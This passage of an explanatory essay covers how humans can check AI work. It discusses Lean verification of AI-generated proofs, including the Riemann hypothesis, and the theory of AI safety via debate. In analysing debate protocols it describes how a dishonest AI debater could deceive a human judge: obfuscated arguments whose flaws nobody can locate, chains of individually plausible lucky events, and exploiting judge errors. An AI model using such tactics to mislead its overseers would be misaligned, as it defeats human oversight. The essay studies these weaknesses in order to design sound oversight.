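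Tymoczko could answer that the hardware might still fail, which is true, but human readers are fallible too. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that equal spheres can't be stacked more densely than in the usual pile of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99% sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a machine check the proof, which took until 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal version has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work.

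### Lean

Most mathematicians who check proofs by computer now use Lean, a programming language in which definitions, statements and proofs are all code. A large part of Lean turns a writer's shorthand into elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks them. This part has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written other versions of the kernel in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

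Lean users also share a library called Mathlib, and a new proof can cite anything in it. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, from over 700 contributors.

Until recently, translating an ordinary proof into Lean took so much work that few people attempted it for major results. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to do the same thing, compiled the code himself. The translation showed that AI systems could now produce complete formal proofs of very hard theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, which is fair, since people had known the theorem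 was true since the 1990s.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them easy to state, and they have become a popular test for AI systems. Early claims were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, then withdrew the claim when mathematicians pointed out that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura (2026), describes another case in *Lean*. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved a $1,000 Erdős problem and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. The formal proof was sound, but Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new, and Marshall Hall had published a counterexample to the same conjecture in 1947, long before Erdős offered the prize.

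A much stronger result came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The disproof used algebraic number theory, a field that seems to have little to do with the question. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that confirmed the argument and rewrote it so that other mathematicians could follow it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human paper with this result to the field's leading journal without hesitation.

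A few experts simplified a proof that people had failed to find for eighty years. They must have had the argument before the announcement, but it isn't clear how long they spent on it. The explanation came before the complete formal check. One early attempt at a Lean version used placeholders that the software accepted but that proved nothing, and another assumed the two deepest theorems it needed. Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a version without such assumptions in late June.

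### Navier–Stokes

For OpenAI's next major result, the formal check came first. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up," reaching infinite speed in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, though OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the prize.

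NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours on the problem and produced around 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. The written explanation, a 166-page proof, is roughly a millionth as long as the agents' total output, assuming about 800 tokens per page. Mathematicians still found it very hard to read.

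Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" and doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from it. Yet few mathematicians thought the paper was wrong, because the Lean version compiled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time reviewing the paper.

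In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they hadn't yet released the numerical data file that a key step depends on. Until they do, nobody else can fully check the result.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and most results took computing time equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

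The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean version.

But a manuscript that comes with Lean code isn't necessarily verified. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript's claimed result is a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no particular reason to think that the remaining checks would fail, but by mid-November nobody had carried them out systematically.

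The manuscripts without a Lean version need human readers. If a specialist needed one week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about fourteen years of work, and no single specialist could read them all. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematical community hadn't confirmed the most striking claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. It also reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the results.

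### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the manuscripts claims partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes and returns complex numbers, each with a "real" and an "imaginary" part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can stray from the usual estimate. The OpenAI manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

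Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. If the proof is right, the 7/8 claim is also true, even if the argument in OpenAI's manuscript fails.

The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Another took 28 minutes, according to Xataka. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics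 Institute hasn't accepted the proof for the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Understanding has come much more slowly. Alpöge chose the overall approach, but he says Claude went far beyond him in the last stages and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He also said the work ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he hadn't released. Reading them at ten pages a day would take almost seventy years.

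Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct, about as sure as the Kepler referees were after four years. He also said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and thinks the work of understanding can now begin. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports these reactions and quotes Calegari as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things."

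Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, without AI. Other mathematicians had been reading it for months and were still working through it late in November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Checking those 900 pages, which were written for people, had already taken much longer than the day it took to check the 17 million lines.

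### What Lean leaves to people

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by an AI:

- Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

People can largely answer the last three questions with software. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proves that statement. They also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

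A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and a small mistake is easy to miss. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone wrote a condition on n that no number could satisfy, the statement would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

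A mathematical statement can be short even if its proof is very long. The Riemann hypothesis, which has not been proved, fits on one line in Mathlib. That line means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A reader has to know a few things to see that this is right. Since Lean's natural numbers start at 0, −2(n + 1) covers exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there, which is why the number 1 has to be excluded separately. The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had examined before Alpöge's proof existed. All this might take a number theorist who knows Lean an hour, whether the proof had 17 thousand lines or 17 billion.

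Besides reading a formal statement, people can check it by testing what follows from it. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT tried using the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement were subtly wrong, some of these derivations would probably fail.

Other statements are much longer. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. One formal version of the *statement* relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the concepts. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the proof's statement means, and an AI wrote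 the library that contains them. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof helps rule out errors such as a slip in the definition of a sporadic group, which would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false, and so unprovable. It is less useful against errors that weaken the theorem, such as a definition of "simple group" that leaves out the difficult cases.

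In these examples, the time a person needs to check a statement depends on how many of its concepts are missing from the trusted library, and hardly at all on how hard the proof is. Anyone can state Fermat's Last Theorem, although its proof is very hard. Stating the Hodge conjecture, which nobody has proved, takes thousands of lines. Once experts have checked a definition in Mathlib, later readers can rely on it.

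That advantage depends on experts checking definitions as fast as they are added. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that rushing it would probably cause lasting damage. If experts didn't check the library's definitions, each reader would have to.

People posed all these problems, so the statements had to use human concepts, however strange the concepts in the proofs may be. If an AI proposes its own theorems, the statements may depend on definitions that nobody has seen before. People could then take longer to read those statements as the capability gap widens, even if checking the proofs remains automatic.

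### Lines of Lean and length of explanation

Lean code records every small step, and AI systems currently write it wastefully, so 17 million lines is not good evidence that explanations have become too long for people to follow. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, partly with Richard Taylor, takes about 130 pages for readers who know the earlier work it relies on. Anthropic's formal version has 13 million lines. Hales reports that an AI system's formal proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions had about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. The original human paper has 17 pages.

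So the length of Alpöge's code is weak evidence of how long a good explanation of the Riemann hypothesis would be. Alpöge says that the code "is full of garbage," and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler approach. He may be right, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Experts simplified the proof of the unit distance result as soon as they worked on it, but the Pythagorean triples proof is still unreadable after ten years, perhaps because it has no underlying idea to extract.

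Formal checking can also help people find an explanation. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's because he had doubts about the proof. According to Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through the "thick jungle" of his argument. Formal checking may likewise help people explain the Riemann proof, since software can show which parts of the code the conclusion uses.

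When a mathematical overseer only needs to know whether a theorem is true, the amount they have to check seems to be bounded, at least when people have posed the question. The overseer reads the statement and relies on a proof checker that others have examined, so a longer proof only takes more computing time. The evidence on explanations is much weaker. Mathematicians have had only weeks or months to work on the largest AI proofs, so today's unreadable versions may not be the shortest possible. The problems also differ too much for anyone to plot explanation length against the ability of the system that solved them.

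Mathematics is in this position because its statements are exact and its proofs can be checked completely. Park proposes that AI systems giving consequential advice be required to put their most important claims into a form that a machine can check. This could work for parts of a decision, such as whether a program ever writes outside its own memory. But Park adds that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. To check in Lean that a drug has no slow side effect, someone would have to define "side effect" formally and supply axioms about the human body, and the proof would be only as reliable as those axioms.

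## Debate before a human judge: what the theory proves

A proof checker such as Lean only works on claims written in a formal language. Most of what an AI agent proposes, such as a drug or a business plan, comes with an argument in ordinary language, which no program can check line by line. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having a second AI system look for errors in the argument and a person judge the dispute.

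In Irving and colleagues' game, two AI systems called Alice and Bob see the same question and each give an answer. They then take a fixed number of turns making short statements, and the judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers hope that training AI systems to win this game would make them honest, because they hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

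Irving and colleagues argue that arguments are usually long because they branch into many smaller ones, and that a debate can stay short because it follows a single branch. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches and the weather, but the debate covers only the point that both sides expect to decide the outcome.

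### A dispute over one lemma

Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the proof's first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that this lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know most of these terms, so the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns a single inference.

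That inference may still contain unfamiliar words. In the example, both sides accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Bob concludes that the free functor is unique, and Alice denies it. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Bob's conclusion follows. In the same way, if a country has one capital and every capital has one mayor, only one person is mayor of the country's capital.

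Alice can't escape by attacking one statement after another, because calling Lemma 23.8 the *first* mistake commits her to everything before it. A small experiment in the same paper suggests that such commitments matter. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed six of its pixels to a third program, the judge. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar.

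Irving and colleagues expected the lemma example to make readers uneasy, and that unease is justified. Mathematicians in this field often use "unique" in a weaker technical sense than the everyday one. The judge wouldn't know that, so the debaters have to notice and explain any such ambiguity. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a hundred-statement debate without being able to follow the whole debate.

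### Halving the disagreement

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 100. There are 25, but Alice says 26. She must then give separate counts for the numbers below 50 and the rest, and the two must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 15 and 11, Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide her 11 between two smaller ranges. After at most seven divisions they reach a single number, perhaps 91, that Alice has counted as prime. The judge only has to check whether 91 is prime, and it isn't, because 91 = 7 × 13.

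Doubling the range adds only one division. For the primes below 2^40 (about a trillion), the debate takes 40 divisions, and the judge still tests one number.

Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These include perfect play in board games of limited length. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy because they don't expect real AI systems to solve all such problems. Even in the prime-counting example, Bob needs to have counted the primes himself to know which half is wrong.

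### Reading 43 bits out of a trillion

In cross-examination, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other picks one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out the minimum number of bits the judge has to read, which they call the debate query complexity.

They represent the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. As a small example, take a rule that approves a plan if at least two of three inspectors vote for it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and votes a, b and c, five gates are enough:

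1. Gate 1 outputs 1 if a and b are both 1.
2. Gate 2 outputs 1 if a and c are both 1.
3. Gate 3 outputs 1 if b and c are both 1.
4. Gate 4 outputs 1 if gate 1 or gate 2 does.
5. Gate 5 outputs 1 if gate 3 or gate 4 does, and its output is the answer.

Suppose a and c are 1 and b is 0. The answer is 1, but Alice claims it is 0, and she has to write down an output for every gate. If she correctly writes 0, 1 and 0 for the first three gates and then writes 0 for the last two, Bob points to gate 4, which should output 1 because gate 2 does. If she writes 0 for gate 2 instead, Bob points to gate 2 and the judge looks up a and c. Any other lie fails in the same way, because a wrong answer requires at least one wrong gate. If every gate followed from its inputs, starting from the real votes, the last gate would be right.

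For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob means, then reads Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs, for a total of at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. A circuit of 2^40 gates requires 43 bits, and a circuit of 2^80 gates requires 83, about as many as a computer uses to store ten letters. Each doubling of the computation adds one bit, which is slow enough growth to count as the bounded regime.

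Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can consult only about 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must therefore read at least log₂(n) bits. Choosing positions at random could reduce this by at most about three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

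They conclude that the judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the lower limit, and the number they prove to be sufficient depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit with n^5 gates, it is 103 bits. That is still very little to read, and the true number may be much closer to 20. Proving that a problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that its circuit needs at least 8n gates, which is more than the limit of about 5n that anyone has proved for such a problem.

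### What the judge relies on

Alice's list still grows in proportion to the computation. For 2^40 gates it takes up 137 gigabytes, and a person reading at the rate Suzuki and Wang estimate would need 275 years to get through it. For 2^80 gates it takes up about 150 billion terabytes. The judge can read so little only because Bob has gone through the rest. The few bits the judge reads don't explain the answer, and they are a warrant for it only under some assumptions:

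- Both debaters are able enough. Alice must be able to produce the whole computation, and Bob must be able to find any error in it. The proof ensures this by giving them unlimited computing power.
- The judge can decide the disputed step. Anyone can check a gate, but a step in an ordinary argument might be "this study has no serious flaw".
- Someone can write the computation out in steps, and a wrong conclusion always involves a wrong step.

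Irving and colleagues suggest using the same AI model for both debaters, so that Alice can't lie in ways that are beyond Bob. This makes the debaters equally able, but it doesn't ensure that Bob can find every error.

The judge also needs access to the facts. If the debaters disagree about how a coin landed and neither can show the judge the coin, debating won't help. And some conclusions may not break down into steps. AlphaZero's evaluation that White is better after a queen sacrifice comes from a huge number of calculations inside a neural network, and there may be no steps that a chess player could check one at a time.

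Chance creates another difficulty. Suppose a plan depends on a hundred independent events, each with a 50% chance of going well, and Alice describes a future in which they all do. That future has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of happening, but no single event in it is implausible, so Bob can't point to a wrong step. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 and left it open.

### A flaw that neither side can find

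The most serious objection to debate is that Bob may know that Alice's argument contains an error but be unable to find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, and researchers call such arguments obfuscated.

Lucas was in Bob's position with 2^67 − 1, which he knew to be composite without knowing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 12.1 billion, so she argues that no number from 2 to 12.1 billion divides it. She splits this range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

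Bob knows from Lucas's result that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, he has about a one in ten chance of picking the right interval, and Alice then splits the interval he picked into ten as well. By the time they reach a single number, Bob has about a 1 in 12 billion chance of having found the factor. He will almost certainly have picked a number that doesn't divide 2^67 − 1, so the judge will correctly decide that step for Alice.

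Modern software would solve Bob's problem here, but not if the number were much larger. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product of two very large random primes. Both debaters can quickly confirm that the number is composite, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal states, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. That doesn't help Bob here, because Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

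Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in Barnes and Christiano's earlier experiments with human debaters. They take this as a sign that such arguments are likely in some debate settings.

Changing the rule for who wins does not easily fix this. If Bob loses whenever he cannot locate an error, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If Bob can win by insisting there is an error somewhere, an honest Alice loses whenever her argument is too long for anyone to check completely. Making both debaters more capable might not help either, since Bob would find more errors but Alice could construct larger arguments.

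### Writing out every step

One reply is to forbid the large claims that make obfuscation possible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. In the factoring example, she could no longer claim that an interval of a billion numbers contains no factor without writing out every division. Bob could then repeat each one with no more work than it took her.

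In the basic version, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs the same number of human judgements however long the argument is. If people always give the same answer to the same question, one judgement is enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version of debate for uncertain judgements. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters consider the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

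This version also stops Alice from inventing a run of lucky events. For each uncertain step, each debater independently supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, which gives a random result as long as at least one debater is honest. The outcome is "yes" if the result is at most the probability Alice gave. If Alice gave 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.17 and the outcome is "yes".

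The number of human judgements in this version depends on how much small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. If changing the probability of every answer by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than Kε, the number of judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. When K is 1, the protocol as written samples the disputed judgement about 20 million times, though a more careful analysis could probably reduce this. For an argument of T steps, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

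Alice also has to write everything out, which can be a lot of work. A programmer, for example, would need to document why every part of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI systems might do computations that have no reasonably short record that a person could check.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

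Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets Alice make large claims again but no longer requires Bob to find the error:

1. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

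Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. In the factoring example, Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which is false either. The claim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore earns little from an argument that would have beaten him under the old rules.

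Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions, without using vastly more computing power than she does. However, their upper bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to be small.

The protocol also makes some true conclusions harder to defend. Suppose Alice is honest and her conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of which are true. A dishonest Bob can say that one of them must be false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. With a thousand subclaims, each estimate would be off by only 0.1 percentage points.

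For this reason, the protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument whose conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, she loses on average and the overseer misses that conclusion, as with Christiano's rule of rejecting whatever can't be checked.

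The original main theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026, about a year after the original.

### 66 papers or 50

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues published in October 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

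Their example is a conclusion that holds if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are wrong. Bob then has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false claim by checking one of those 66 papers at random. But if Alice says that 50 papers support the conclusion, one false claim would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

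| | 66 of 99 papers | 50 of 99 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that must be false if the conclusion is | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds a false claim | 26% | 2% |
| Chance that 20 random checks find one | 99.7% | 33% |
| Sensitivity ρ | 3.9 | 50 |

In this protocol, ρ is the fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob weights the subclaims so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ. With 66 papers, he can give each a weight of 1/17. Any 17 papers then have a total weight of 1, and all 66 have a total of 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

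If a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims, each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 99. If Alice instead has three arguments for a conclusion, each enough on its own, ρ is 1. If that conclusion is false, all three arguments must be wrong, so Bob can check any of them. Adding independent support makes an argument longer but easier to check.

The judge may not be able to decide whether a paper supports the conclusion, so Alice may have to split that claim too. The depth, d, is the number of times the debaters split a claim before they reach one the judge can decide. If Alice splits each claim into 99 and the depth is 5, there are 99^5 claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion. If ρ is 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 4^5 (1 in 1,024) chance of following an error all the way to the bottom. Repeating the debate about 3,100 times would give a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion.

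This guarantee holds for every question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate, Bob may need a strategy designed for the particular Alice he faces.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better without some new kind of access to human judgement. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements. For example, being right 95% of the time requires at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements, or 922 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument. With fewer judgements, there is always some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion but would probably be missed.

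The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask. A protocol might do better if it could use the inner workings of human judgement, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the known methods for doing this with computer programs could be adapted to people. They also mention a method by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that needs no second debater if the conclusion would still hold despite errors in a small fraction of the judgements.

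The amount of work can therefore grow very quickly if either the depth or ρ increases. With ρ at 4, a depth of 5 and one minute per judgement, the 4^5 judgements take about 17 hours. At a depth of 10, they take two years without a break. If the depth stays at 5 but every conclusion rests on a majority of one, ρ is 50 and the judgements take almost 600 years. With 99 subclaims per split and ρ at 4, each extra level makes the argument 99 times larger and the checking four times longer. The checking grows much more slowly than it would if the judge read everything, but much faster than in cross-examination with unlimited debaters, which needs only one extra bit per doubling.

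These totals include both Bob's questions and the judge's. If Bob can predict how people would answer, he can do most of the searching himself and show the judge only the false claim he finds. The computation needed would then grow while the judge's work stayed small. But this requires accurate predictions, and Bob's may be least accurate for the unfamiliar claims that a very capable system would make.

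Debate therefore seems best suited to conclusions that have a lot of independent support, as in much of empirical science. It is worst suited to claims that nothing will go wrong. If a drug is safe only when each of q possible side effects is absent, ρ equals q and the protocol takes no less work than checking every claim. Yudkowsky's objection to checking an AI's plan for a pivotal act concerned this kind of claim. L(g) depends on the depth and sensitivity of arguments, and the theorems do not establish whether either increases as AI systems become more capable.

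### When the judge is wrong

Most of these proofs treat the judge's answer to the final question as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes, and experiments can measure how often. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, or training people to judge.

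A wrong verdict can do more harm when developers use debates to train the AI, because the AI learns from it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), using a model in which the debaters face a series of questions. For each one, they propose an answer, argue about it and receive the judge's verdict, but they never find out the correct answer. They also have to infer the judge's standards from the verdicts.

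In one example, the correct answer is either "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. Each debater has two possible arguments, and one of the four combinations misleads the judge. Debaters who cooperate can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. This changes if there are 3k questions and, in a random third of the rounds, the verdict is wrong whatever the debaters argue. The verdict is right in three quarters of the remaining rounds, so it is right half the time overall and gives the debaters no more information than a coin toss. They get about 1.5k answers wrong, although the verdict was bound to be wrong in only about k rounds.

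In general, wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. Let d now stand for the largest number of mistakes that the best learning strategy can make when every verdict is correct (this d is unrelated to depth). Lechner and colleagues prove that for some kinds of judge, k wrong verdicts can force any strategy to make on the order of dk mistakes. Roughly, a wrong verdict can make the debaters reject the correct account of the judge's standards, and they may make about d more mistakes before they recover. One strategy that uses random choices makes at most 16dk mistakes on average.

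Both limits assume that the debaters cooperate to find the truth. The lower limit should also apply to debaters who oppose each other, because cooperating debaters could always make the same moves, but opposing debaters may do worse than the upper limit. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opponents who each play their own side well can get half the answers wrong. But an overseer who doesn't trust the AI can't simply have the debaters cooperate, since one of them may be trying to deceive.

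In ordinary learning, where the AI sees an answer after every question, an AI that received wrong answers 1% of the time could eventually bring its own error rate close to 1%. If a judge of debates is wrong 1% of the time and d is 20, the AI's error rate could stay at 20%, give or take a constant factor, however long it trains.

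## Experiments that vary the gap between overseer and system

The debate theorems don't show how often real judges pick the right side, or whether judging gets harder as the debaters become more capable. To find out, several groups of researchers have paired people or weaker AI models with more capable systems and counted how often the overseer was right.

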